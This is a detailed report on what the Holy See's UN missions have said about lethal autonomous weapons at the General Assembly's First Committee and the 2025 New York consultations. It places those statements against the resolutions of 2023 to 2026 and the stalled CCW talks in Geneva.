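# The Holy See's statements on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly's First Committee

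## Who speaks for the Holy See at the UN, and what has the General Assembly decided on autonomous weapons?

The Holy See, the central government of the Roman Catholic Church, is a permanent observer at the United Nations, so its diplomats can speak but not vote. Since 2014 they have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They make this case in New York, before the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security (the First Committee), and in Geneva, at meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers.

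For most of this period, states had no agreed definition of LAWS. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining them, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The statements and resolutions of 2023 to 2025 all predate that text, so governments that endorsed the same words about LAWS may have meant different weapons.

### The Holy See and its two missions

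In international law the Holy See is a sovereign entity distinct from Vatican City, the enclave in Rome that became a state under the Lateran Treaty of 1929. The pope heads both, but it is the Holy See that exchanges ambassadors with other governments, joins treaties and has been an observer at the UN since 1964.

Like many governments, the Holy See has one mission in New York, where the General Assembly and the Security Council meet, and another in Geneva, where the CCW's members and the Human Rights Council meet. Both missions report to the Vatican's Secretariat of State, but each has its own head and delivers its own speeches.

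Archbishop Gabriele Caccia led the New York mission from 2019, including when it made its First Committee statements of 2023 to 2025. He left on 7 March 2026, when Pope Leo XIV made him apostolic nuncio, or papal ambassador, to the United States, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026). The post had no permanent holder until 25 July, when the pope chose Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, according to the mission's *Appointment of the Permanent Observer of the Holy See*. El-Kassis is a Lebanese diplomat who had been nuncio to the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. In Geneva, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero took over the mission in June 2023, a few months before the General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons.

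### What an observer may do

"Permanent Observer" is the title of both the Holy See and the head of its mission, who ranks roughly as an ambassador. The General Assembly set out the Holy See's rights as an observer in Resolution 58/314 of 1 July 2004. The Holy See may speak in the Assembly's general debate, and on other agenda items after the member states. It may also reply to other delegations, circulate its communications as official UN documents and raise points of order about proceedings that involve it. It may not vote or put forward candidates.

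Under the 2004 resolution, the Holy See can co-sponsor only drafts that mention it, and the resolutions on autonomous weapons do not. Its name is therefore missing from the lists of sponsors, as it is from the voting records. Neither absence is evidence that it lacks enthusiasm for the resolutions. Readers have to look for its views on them in its speeches and written submissions.

In Geneva, by contrast, the Holy See is a full member of the CCW, or "High Contracting Party" in the treaty's terms, having joined in 1997. It sits in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW working group on autonomous weapons, on the same footing as France or Brazil. Since the CCW takes decisions by consensus, any party can hold one up. Russia did so in November 2026, when it blocked the opening session of the treaty's Seventh Review Conference over the European Union's speaking rights. Delegates then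 spent the whole week in informal session, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). On paper the Holy See has the same power to object. In New York it cannot block decisions, but it can address every UN member, including many that have never joined the CCW.

### How the First Committee works

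All UN member states belong to the First Committee, which meets each year from October into November. The session opens with a general debate on the whole disarmament agenda, followed by thematic debates on subjects such as nuclear weapons, outer space and conventional weapons. Autonomous weapons usually come up in the debate on conventional weapons. The committee then votes on draft resolutions, and the General Assembly votes again on the committee's recommendations in plenary session, usually in December.

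The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons took this route in seven weeks. Twenty-one states signed the draft of 14 October, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), numbered L.41. Vanuatu had joined them by the time Austria's delegate introduced the draft in a speech on conventional weapons. The committee approved it on 6 November, and the plenary adopted it on 1 December as Resolution 80/57, the 57th resolution of the Assembly's 80th session.

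During the voting stage, delegations may make general statements, explain their votes and ask for separate votes on individual paragraphs. On 1 November 2023, for instance, the committee took 21 separate votes to deal with eight resolutions on conventional weapons. The Holy See has no vote, so the debates are its main chance to influence other delegations.

A resolution that passes both votes still creates no legal duty to disarm. Computer Weekly wrote in its coverage of the 2023 text that UN resolutions express the opinion or will of the body that adopts them, and that only Security Council resolutions are binding. For a ban to have legal force, states would have to negotiate and join a new treaty or a protocol to an existing one, which UN documents call a "legally binding instrument".

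### The call for a treaty by 2026

In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in a policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, that states conclude such an instrument by 2026. It would ban LAWS that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. IHL requires armed forces, among other things, to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

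Guterres repeated the deadline on 5 October 2023 in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. They asked world leaders to open negotiations on clear prohibitions and restrictions and to finish them by 2026. "Setting clear international red lines will benefit all States," they argued. They did not propose to outlaw every weapon with autonomous functions. The UN and the Red Cross renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, again without demanding a blanket ban, as ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) notes.

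The Secretary-General can recommend a treaty, but only states can decide to negotiate one. In their General Assembly resolutions, states have been far more cautious than he was in his call for a treaty.

### The resolutions of 2023 to 2025

Seventy states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the First Committee in 2022. A year later, a cross-regional group led by Austria followed with a draft resolution, and the committee has approved an Austrian-led text each year since. The table lists the votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

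| Resolution | First Committee | Plenary | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 164–5–8 (1 November 2023) | 152–4–11 (22 December 2023) | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and others |
| 79/62 | 161–3–13 (5 November 2024) | 166–3–15 (2 December 2024) | Two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 80/57 | 156–5–8 (6 November 2025) | 164–6–7 (1 December 2025) | Further work by CCW parties on elements of an instrument |

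In its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the challenges these weapons raise, in particular through the GGE. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of "Member States and observer States" on those challenges and on "the role of humans in the use of force", to invite contributions from the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report back the following year. It also put the subject on the agenda of its next session. The term "observer States" covers the Holy See and the State of Palestine, so the Holy See was formally invited to contribute even though it had no part in adopting the resolution.

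Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the draft in committee, and China, Iran and Israel were among those that abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Russia objected to the forum as much as to the subject, because it regards the GGE, where it can withhold consensus, as the proper place for the discussion. The sponsors have partly addressed this objection, as each of the three resolutions praises the group's work and none creates a rival to it.

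Even so, in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly agreed to hold two days of open informal consultations in New York in 2025, which took place that May. The talks were to be "in full complementarity" with the GGE and, if possible, follow one of its meetings. The Assembly again invited observer states, this time to participate fully. It also urged the GGE to complete its mandate "preferably by the end of 2025". Human Rights Watch (2024) welcomed the consultations as a new forum and the vote as a reason to open treaty negotiations, though the resolution itself does not open them.

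Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 resolution. Klare, in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, reports 161 votes in favour in committee and 166 in plenary. Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada account for the difference, according to a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Shifts of this size are common and are weak evidence of a change in policy, since delegations often miss one of the two votes.

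The 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), comes closest to the subject of a treaty. It calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing "the set of elements for an instrument" that the GGE was drafting, "with a view to future negotiations". But the GGE's mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), is to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the outcome could be a treaty protocol or a political declaration with no legal force. The Assembly set no date for the future negotiations and did not schedule another round of consultations in New York; it only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges".

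Few states opposed the 2025 text, but they now included the United States, which had supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and this time joined Russia in voting no. The UN library's catalogue record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which gives the plenary result, also lists Russia among the "additional sponsors". This is probably a cataloguing error, since Russia voted against the text.

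None of these three resolutions bans a weapon, opens treaty negotiations, or calls for a moratorium, which is a temporary halt to developing or using a weapon while states negotiate. The 2024 and 2025 resolutions come closest to a prohibition, stating in their preambles that any weapon which "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law must not be used". That restates existing law and doesn't specify which autonomous weapons, if any, cannot comply. None of the three uses the phrase "meaningful human control", many treaty supporters' term for the requirement that a person have real control over a weapon's use of force. States settled instead for language on the importance of "the role of humans", without specifying what that role should be.

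The resolutions also stop short of endorsing the Secretary-General's call for a treaty. In 2023 the Assembly recognised his "efforts" without mentioning a treaty. In 2024 it noted his repeated calls to "urgently conclude negotiations of a legally binding instrument". In 2025 it noted calls to "commence" negotiations, along with his remark that the CCW's work was moving in the right direction. In UN drafting, to "note" a call is to acknowledge it without endorsing it. None of the resolutions mentions the 2026 deadline, so a delegation that endorses the deadline or asks for a ban is asking for more than the Assembly has.

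The Assembly has a separate series of resolutions on artificial intelligence in the military domain, which also covers uses of AI other than weapons that choose their own targets. According to the United Nations, the Assembly adopted one of these by 167 votes to 5 on the same day as Resolution 80/57, and agreed to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. The two series are easy to confuse because their titles and dates are similar.

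### The vote of 2026

The First Committee took up autonomous weapons for a fourth year in the autumn of 2026. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of organisations that campaigns for a treaty, reported in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* that 163 states backed the resolution, seven more than in the committee's 2025 vote.

Despite wide support in New York, the CCW's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment to rein in the weapons, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Rauf told Deen that they had avoided the word "negotiate" and, at Russia's insistence, dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. He added that the governments keenest on binding rules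 were increasingly willing to pursue them outside the CCW if it remained blocked. With five weeks of 2026 left, treaty negotiations had not begun, and the Secretary-General's deadline was out of reach.

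## What has the Holy See told the First Committee since 2023?

From 2023 to 2025 the Holy See raised autonomous weapons in the First Committee twice each October, once in the general debate and once in the debate on conventional weapons. In all six speeches it backed the Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026. Its description of the weapons changed from year to year, and in 2025 it wanted states to give up more while they negotiated.

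| Speech | Judgement on the weapons | Position on the 2026 call | Request until a treaty exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2023, general debate | "legally questionable" and "morally abhorrent" | "welcomes" it | None |
| 24 October 2023, conventional weapons | "violate the dictates of public conscience" | "supports" it | Do not develop them |
| About 17 October 2024, general debate | "serious legal and moral concerns" | "strongly welcomes" it | None |
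| About 24 October 2024, conventional weapons | "violate public conscience" | "supports" it | Do not develop them |
| 17 October 2025, general debate | Cross every legal, security, humanitarian and ethical boundary | "strongly urges" states to support it | None |
| 24 October 2025, conventional weapons | Raise the "same concern" as landmines | "strongly supports" it | Neither develop nor employ them |

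The Holy See makes its request to hold off in the meantime only in its speeches on conventional weapons. A reader who compares a general debate speech from one year with a conventional weapons speech from another may therefore mistake the difference between the two debates for a change in policy.

### A few sentences in a long speech

The passages on autonomous weapons are two to four sentences long, in speeches that cover much of the disarmament agenda. In each general debate, the mission addressed nuclear weapons first, rejecting deterrence and urging states to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In the conventional weapons debates, it said more about landmines, small arms and the bombing of towns than about autonomous weapons. In all six speeches, it also condemned military spending or the profits of the arms trade. In 2025, it put the previous year's world military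 spending at 2.7 trillion dollars.

In the general debates of 2023 and 2024, the Holy See's mission treated autonomous weapons as an emerging technology, alongside cyberattacks. In its 2025 speech, it discussed them under conventional arms, after landmines and small arms. The mission does not always mention them when it discusses new technology. Its second speech of 24 October 2023, *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2023), covers cyber security but not autonomous weapons.

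Delegates hear many such speeches. When the committee met on 24 October 2025, the chair said 70 speakers were still waiting to talk about conventional weapons, according to an automatic UN transcript.

### 2023: "morally abhorrent"

Archbishop Caccia gave both of the 2023 speeches, according to *Statements*, the Holy See mission's online list. In the *Statement at the General Debate of the First Committee* (2023), he argued that deadly weapons must stay under human control because only people, who have an individual conscience, can make sure that the weapons' use complies with international humanitarian law. He said that giving machines "the capacity to maim and kill autonomously" was "not only legally questionable, but also morally abhorrent".

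Caccia then welcomed the Secretary-General's recommendation, but he quoted it only up to the word "oversight", leaving out Guterres's condition about compliance with IHL and his proposal to regulate other autonomous weapons. Read literally, the shortened version would ban any autonomous weapon that lacks human control, even one an army could use lawfully, and set no rules for the others. The mission may only have wanted a short quotation, but it restored neither point in its five later speeches.

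On 24 October, in the Holy See's *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2023), Caccia again supported the call and added a request that was not in it, that states "refrain from developing such weapons" until they had a treaty. He argued that the weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects" and that they "violate the dictates of public conscience". The words about conscience come from the Martens clause of IHL, which keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and conscience where no treaty rule applies. Caccia did not name the clause, but it is a natural one to invoke against a weapon that no treaty yet bans.

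The request covered only the development of autonomous weapons, so a government that already had them or bought them from abroad could have complied fully and still used them in battle.

### 2024: softer words in one debate

The Holy See's delegate spoke on the last morning of the 2024 general debate, probably 17 October. The mission's copy of the speech is undated, so the estimate comes from what looks like a time stamp in its web address. The same method gives 24 October for that year's speech on conventional weapons. UN press officers based the headline of *Prospect of Giving Machines Autonomy to Inflict Harm Raises Serious Moral Concerns* on the general debate speech but did not name the speaker.

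The language was milder than Caccia's the year before. The Holy See told the committee that the prospect of machines with "the autonomy to inflict harm and death" raised "serious legal and moral concerns", and dropped the phrase "morally abhorrent". The mission now "strongly" welcomed the Secretary-General's recommendation of a treaty, but described it as a call to "work towards" one by 2026, whereas in 2023 it had quoted the word "conclude".

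The delegate also called artificial intelligence "an increasingly central element in the conduct of hostilities". Neither 2023 speech on the weapons mentions it. He asked for norms to ensure that humans alone control "lethal autonomous weapons". This aim is awkward because a weapon under full human control would not be autonomous in the usual sense. Caccia had avoided the problem in 2023 by writing "deadly weapons" in the corresponding passage.

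The Holy See's 2024 speech on conventional weapons suggests that it did not soften its position that year. It again asked states not to develop autonomous weapons, on the grounds that such weapons could not be morally responsible and violated public conscience. It dropped only the words "the dictates of", so the wording no longer exactly matched the Martens clause. The speech was plainly based on the previous year's text, because both contain the same grammatical slip inside quotation marks, "to conclude, by 2026, of a legally binding instrument". The general debate speech did use a milder phrase, but the demand that followed it barely changed.

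### 2025: every boundary

On 17 October 2025, Archbishop Caccia told the general debate that LAWS "transgress every legal, security, humanitarian and, above all, ethical boundary" (Caccia, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia*). He urged all member states to support the Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026, to prevent the weapons' "development and use". The mission had welcomed that call in earlier years, but now it was also asking other governments to back it.

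The legal part of this claim had hardened most, from "legally questionable" in 2023 to a breach of every legal limit. Caccia did not say which rules he had in mind. His claim also goes further than the General Assembly, which has never found that autonomous weapons as a class break IHL. Caccia put ethics "above all" the other boundaries, and the ethical charge is the one his mission had made most consistently.

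He also described the weapons as operating "without meaningful human control", a phrase that the mission had not used in its four earlier speeches on the subject. It had previously borrowed the Secretary-General's "human control or oversight", or spoken in 2024 of "adequate human oversight". The new term does not settle much. In 2024 the Secretary-General collected governments' views on autonomous weapons in a report to the UN General Assembly, numbered A/79/88. Some wanted the various concepts of human control clarified, and according to one view a focus on "meaningful human control" was not useful at all. Governments suggested several things that control might require:

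- enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law
- the ability to limit its tasks, its targets, and how long and over what area it operates
- the ability to change its mission or switch it off

The Holy See did not tell the First Committee which of these it considers necessary. A government could accept the Holy See's principle and still argue that its own weapons comply with it.

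A week later, on 24 October, the Holy See (2025) told the debate on conventional weapons that until a treaty on autonomous weapons is in place, "all States must refrain from developing or employing them". LiCAS News identifies Caccia as the speaker. The word "employing" extended the mission's interim request to the use of weapons that governments already had, and "must" replaced "urges". In substance this is a moratorium. The Holy See (2025) had used the word "moratorium" in the Security Council a month before, but it does not occur in any of the six First Committee speeches.

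### The comparison with landmines

In the same speech, Caccia made the only argument by analogy in the series, comparing autonomous weapons to anti-personnel mines. Several states had recently left the Ottawa Convention, which bans these mines, and he called this a matter "of grave concern". He argued that mines are incompatible with international law and the principles of humanity because they do lasting and indiscriminate harm and anyone can set them off by accident, "especially innocent civilians". He extended the "same concern" to "all weapons systems that operate without meaningful human control and oversight".

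Autonomous weapons do resemble landmines. A soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, and at the moment it explodes, nobody decides that the victim should die. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may be in much the same position, because the strike depends on what the sensors detect and how the software classifies it. It may come hours later, out of the operator's sight.

Caccia's "same concern" could be that a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, or that it kills without a human decision. If he meant the first, a defender of autonomous weapons could reply that software might learn to distinguish combatants from civilians, and that engineers could make the weapon shut down after an hour, whereas a mine can lie in the ground for decades. The comparison would then rule out only autonomous weapons without such safeguards. If he meant the lack of a human decision,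 better sensors would not resolve the concern.

His next sentence supports the second reading: "Decisions over life and death must not be surrendered to machines." He objects to machines making these decisions, however accurately, which fits the mission's earlier insistence on conscience. On that reading, the comparison mainly shows that states have already outlawed one weapon that kills without a human decision at that moment, and it is a weaker guide to how far a new ban should reach.

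Caccia's sentence about "all weapons systems" does not include the word "lethal" and is broader than the treaty he supported in the following lines, which would cover only lethal autonomous systems. Several governments told the Secretary-General in 2024 that certain automatic air and missile defences should not count as LAWS, because they are defensive, work predictably and have caused no legal controversy in decades of use. Whether Caccia's "same concern" extends to these defences depends on what "meaningful" control requires, which he did not specify.

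By October 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left the landmine ban, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See ‘deeply concerned’ by withdrawals from international weapons treaties*. These withdrawals are an uncomfortable part of the precedent, because a treaty against autonomous weapons could also lose members if they felt threatened.

### October 2026: a new speaker

Archbishop El-Kassis, Caccia's successor, returned to the subject in his first autumn at the UN. According to Zazoom's *La Santa Sede alle Nazioni Unite* (2026), an Italian repost of a Vatican News summary dated 15 October, he called for an instrument that would regulate the development and use of artificial intelligence in armaments and secure accountability and "solid" protection for civilians and infrastructure. The summary places his remarks in the debates of the Assembly's 81st session but doesn't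 name a committee. He probably made them in the First Committee's general debate, since the subject was disarmament and the date falls within that debate's usual weeks.

If the summary is accurate, El-Kassis asked for something different from his predecessor: regulation of AI in armaments, a much larger field than LAWS, rather than prohibition of a weapon. He would also have come closer to the part of the Secretary-General's recommendation that Caccia left out. But the summary is a journalist's paraphrase of a few lines, in another language, so it is weak evidence on a point that depends on one verb. El-Kassis may well have asked for a ban in the same speech. The summary mentions neither the 2026 deadline, by then less than three months away, nor any halt to development in the meantime.

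Press reports of his other October speeches on disarmament add little on autonomous weapons:

- Dhawa (2026), in *Vatican calls for nuclear disarmament, warns of AI risks*, reported on 20 October a Holy See warning about the expansion of nuclear arsenals, with AI as a further danger.
- On 21 October El-Kassis gave a statement on outer space, according to ICN's *Vatican at UN Statement on Outer Space* (2026).
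- He told a General Assembly committee that withdrawals from the landmine and cluster munition treaties "threaten decades of progress in humanitarian disarmament", as Catholic Culture reported on 31 October.

The last of these took up the theme Caccia had discussed before turning to autonomous weapons a year earlier. Catholic Culture does not mention whether El-Kassis also turned to autonomous weapons, but its item is so brief that the omission is not evidence that he didn't.

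### Were the speeches about Resolution 78/241?

The Holy See did not name Resolution 78/241, either of its successors or any of the drafts in any of the six speeches. So although it gave the speeches in the same committee and within weeks of the votes, their wording does not support reading them as its verdict on the Austrian-led resolutions. The UN document it cited, in the footnotes to three of the speeches, is the policy brief in which the Secretary-General made his recommendation.

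Timing partly explains this for 2023. The committee did not act on that year's conventional weapons drafts until 1 November, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). That was a week after the later of Caccia's two speeches, so there was no resolution yet to praise or criticise. But the mission does sometimes comment on drafts. In his general debate speech that year, Caccia looked "favorably" on one from Kazakhstan and Kiribati about the legacy of nuclear weapons, and he complained that the committee had adopted two competing resolutions on cyberspace.

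The Holy See's mission did not mention Resolution 78/241 in 2024 or 2025, though in 2024 it welcomed a consensus report on cyber security and the outcome of a review conference on small arms. In 2025 it also did not mention the consultations on autonomous weapons held that May.

The speeches are best described as support for the Secretary-General's call, made in a committee that was dealing with a more modest text. Caccia asked member states to support a treaty on 17 October 2025, three days after the date on that year's draft. His listeners knew a vote was coming, so his request could be read as implicitly linked to the draft. But the draft contained neither a ban nor a deadline, and a government could vote for it while still opposing the treaty.

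The Holy See also did not tell the First Committee where states should negotiate, a question Russia and the resolution's sponsors had been arguing over. None of the six speeches mentions the CCW or its Group of Governmental Experts.

### No reply in the Secretary-General's report

The Holy See had a more direct opportunity to respond to Resolution 78/241. On 1 February 2024, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs sent a diplomatic note to all member and observer states, asking for the views the resolution had requested. The Secretary-General's report of 1 July (A/79/88) reproduces the replies that arrived by 25 May.

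The report's contents pages list 43 replies from individual states, two from groups of states and one from the European Union. The Holy See is not among them, alone or as part of a group. Its observer status did not prevent it from replying, since the State of Palestine, the other observer state, sent its own reply and joined one of the group replies. So the report's summary of governments' views on autonomous weapons, including the passages on human control, does not draw on a submission from the Holy See.

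The Holy See may still have answered, because the disarmament office said it would post later replies on its website, in the original language, and the printed report would not show them. The report also does not explain why any state is missing. The mission was working on related subjects while the consultation was open. On 3 April 2024 it addressed a working group on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, according to the Holy See list of statements.

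## What did the Holy See do at the May 2025 consultations in New York?

The Holy See's delegate spoke twice at the May 2025 consultations, in a session on humanitarian questions and in one on ethics. Governments had met to discuss the Secretary-General's report, issued ten months earlier, which contains no reply from the Holy See. Neither the UN nor the Holy See's mission appears to have published a text or transcript of either speech, and the only known record of their content is a passing remark by another speaker.

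### Two days of talks

The General Assembly called the meeting in Resolution 79/62, and it took place at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. It was the first international meeting at the UN in New York specifically on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states*. Delegates met to exchange views, with no mandate to negotiate. The resolution asked them to discuss "the full range of views received" by the Secretary-General, including proposals that the GGE had not yet examined in detail. *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (Minor, 2024) says the two-day limit followed "a concerted push" by states that opposed holding discussions outside the CCW.

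Observer states could take part fully, so the Holy See needed no special permission to speak. The Red Cross, campaign groups, scientists and companies could also attend. The most important newcomers were countries outside the CCW, which has 128 parties. More than 60 UN members can therefore attend the GGE only as observers. Officials from 96 countries came to New York, at least two dozen of them from states that have not joined the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a news release of 21 May. Other campaigners for a treaty give the same total, but they work closely together and may have used the same list.

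Guterres and Spoljaric opened the meeting with video messages. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*, Guterres described machines that can take lives without human control as "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. The rest of the programme consisted of briefings, each followed by comments from the floor.

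| Session | Date | Who briefed delegates | Did the Holy See speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work of the GGE | 12 May | The group's chair | No |
| The Secretary-General's report | 12 May | UN disarmament office, Stop Killer Robots | No |
| Legal considerations | 12 May | UN human rights office, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | No |
| Humanitarian considerations | 12 May | UN humanitarian office, Red Cross | Yes |
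| Security considerations | 13 May | UN disarmament research institute, UN drugs and crime office | No |
| Technological considerations | 13 May | A computer scientist from Chile, UN disarmament research institute | No |
| Ethical considerations | 13 May | Two academics, from Liverpool and Beijing | Yes |
| Regional and global conferences | 13 May | Costa Rica | No |

Several of these subjects get little time in Geneva. The GGE's mandate calls for expertise on "legal, military, and technological aspects" but does not mention ethics. The CCW deals with armed conflict, whereas delegates in New York discussed how police and border guards might use autonomous weapons. Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland argued that the weapons threaten the right to life, which also applies in peacetime. In *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them*, Acheson (2025) reported Malawi's warning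 that biased algorithms could lead to killing based on skin colour, gender or race. Other speakers proposed that a treaty include help for victims and repair of environmental damage.

### Two speeches without a published text

The evidence that the Holy See spoke is a list of speakers, Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, follows UN meetings closely. For both sessions, the list places the Holy See after the last member state and before the campaign groups, the usual place for an observer.

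The list gives the delegate's title, "Mr.", but not his name. Every man on the list has that title, including the Secretary-General, so the delegate could have been Archbishop Caccia or one of his staff. Caccia spoke at another UN meeting on 13 May, about child labour and the recruitment of children into armed conflict, but he could have attended both.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, posted the statements it received from participants, which include none from the Holy See. This is not unusual, since the page has texts from only three of the eight member states that spoke in the humanitarian session (Austria, Costa Rica and Kiribati) and one of the nine that spoke in the ethical session (Austria). Delegates at informal meetings often speak from notes or do not submit their texts, so the absence does not suggest that the Holy See wanted to keep its remarks private.

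The mission's newsletter for May does not include a statement from the consultations either. It summarises four statements at the UN: two at meetings on AI and technology for development, the one on children, and one in the Security Council (Holy See Mission, 2025). Caccia delivered all four. A more junior diplomat may have spoken at the consultations, and the newsletter may have covered only the archbishop's speeches, but the mission has not explained the omission.

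The passing remark comes from Peter Asaro, who spoke next in the ethical session, representing the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who favour a ban. He argued that new law on autonomous weapons should rest on "principles which transcend human laws". ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) gives as examples human dignity, which one of the academics had discussed, and "ethical decisions as discussed by the Representative of the Holy See".

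The Holy See's delegate talked about ethical decisions on 13 May, and Asaro endorsed the point. In his remark, Asaro did not say which decisions the delegate meant, or whether the delegate asked for a ban, a moratorium or a treaty by 2026. There is no similar remark about the humanitarian session the day before.

IHL requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage before an attack. Asaro argued that computers cannot do this, because the value of a life or of a family's home is not a number, and any figure a programmer assigns to it is arbitrary. In his view, training software to learn such values from data does not help, because people then give up responsibility for the values altogether. He also objected to any weapon designed to target people, because its makers in effect approve the killing before anyone knows the circumstances.

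Much of Asaro's speech is close to what the Holy See has said elsewhere about machines and conscience, but it is not a reliable guide to the delegate's speech. Asaro accepted that automated weapons might attack military vehicles and installations if humans could safely supervise them, while Caccia had made no such allowance in the First Committee.

The delegate's choice of sessions fits the mission's emphasis on ethics. Asaro remarked that ethics had not been the main focus of substantive discussion in the GGE for many years, so New York gave the Holy See a chance to discuss its preferred subject that Geneva had not. But two sessions are weak evidence of a strategy, especially for a small mission with other meetings to attend.

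### The dispute over New York and Geneva

*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* shows governments arguing about the forum on the first morning, after a briefing from the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. He described the group's "rolling text", a draft of elements that might form the basis of an instrument. The draft included a working description of the weapons, possible prohibitions and regulations, and rules on accountability. Members still disagreed about basic points, such as how directly a person must control a weapon. In den Bosch asked whether an operator who takes a device out of its box has exercised control. "Probably not," he said, but the group had yet to decide where to draw the line.

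He welcomed the New York talks, saying that outside initiatives could take up subjects his group had neither the mandate nor the time to discuss. But he defended the slow pace of the talks in Geneva. The CCW's parties include all the major military powers, and he thought it better to spend longer on an agreement with "everybody on board" than to quickly reach one that few militarily significant states would support.

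Australia then spoke for 21 countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. "A process outside the GGE would take us backwards rather than forwards," its delegate argued in the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The 21 countries gave three main reasons:

- The GGE already had the military, technical and legal expertise that the subject requires.
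- Its session in March had made progress.
- It offered the best chance of a result that every state could accept.

The Holy See did not object to the consultations themselves, which it described as an opportunity to tell other countries about the GGE's work and invite them to join the CCW. It thanked the resolution's sponsors for making clear that the consultations would support the GGE.

Acheson reports that Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States objected to any "parallel" track, and counts them among the states that have systematically blocked meaningful results in Geneva. But South Korea had also joined Australia's statement, which was more accommodating than Acheson's description of the four suggests, so not all the states defending the Geneva talks opposed regulation.

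Most participants replied that the New York talks complemented the GGE, and many added that the group had made too little progress. Brazil complained of a "diminishing culture of consensus", in which states behave as if they had a veto over the substance of talks and even agendas. Egypt said technology had far outpaced diplomacy and asked whether governments were using an outdated mandate to address a moving target. It described the mandate as almost a decade old. The group was established in 2016, but states agreed its current mandate in 2023. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, wanted all UN members to help shape the rules, whatever their size or technological capability.

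Supporters of each forum tend to play down its weakness. In Geneva, a country that is building autonomous weapons can block a treaty against them. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of doing this repeatedly. The General Assembly can open negotiations by a vote, so no single government can stop it, but it cannot make the military powers sign the resulting treaty. The value of a treaty without them would depend on how much it influenced countries that didn't sign it, and the delegates in New York had no way to settle that.

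### Has the Holy See chosen a forum?

The Holy See is not on the list of speakers for the session in which governments argued about Geneva and New York. It may have mentioned the question in one of its two speeches, but there is no record that it did.

The Holy See's published statements do not settle this question. On 22 May, nine days after the consultations ended, the Holy See Mission (2025) told the Security Council that it "strongly supports" a treaty prohibiting LAWS by 2026, but it did not say in that passage where states should negotiate one. The Holy See also did not say where when it asked the Council for a moratorium and a treaty that September.

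In Geneva, the Holy See has encouraged the GGE without claiming that only the group should deal with the subject. Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024) shows that in August 2024 the Holy See's delegation supported the chair's plan to identify weapons that are wholly or partly incompatible with IHL and to base prohibitions and restrictions on that work. The delegation was supporting a way of working, which leaves open who should adopt the final treaty.

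In another Geneva statement that year, the Holy See welcomed a conference on autonomous weapons held outside the CCW, in Vienna in April. It praised the "prominent role given to ethical considerations" there and took this and similar conferences as signs of growing public concern. So it evidently does not mind discussion elsewhere, though it could still want the CCW to negotiate the treaty.

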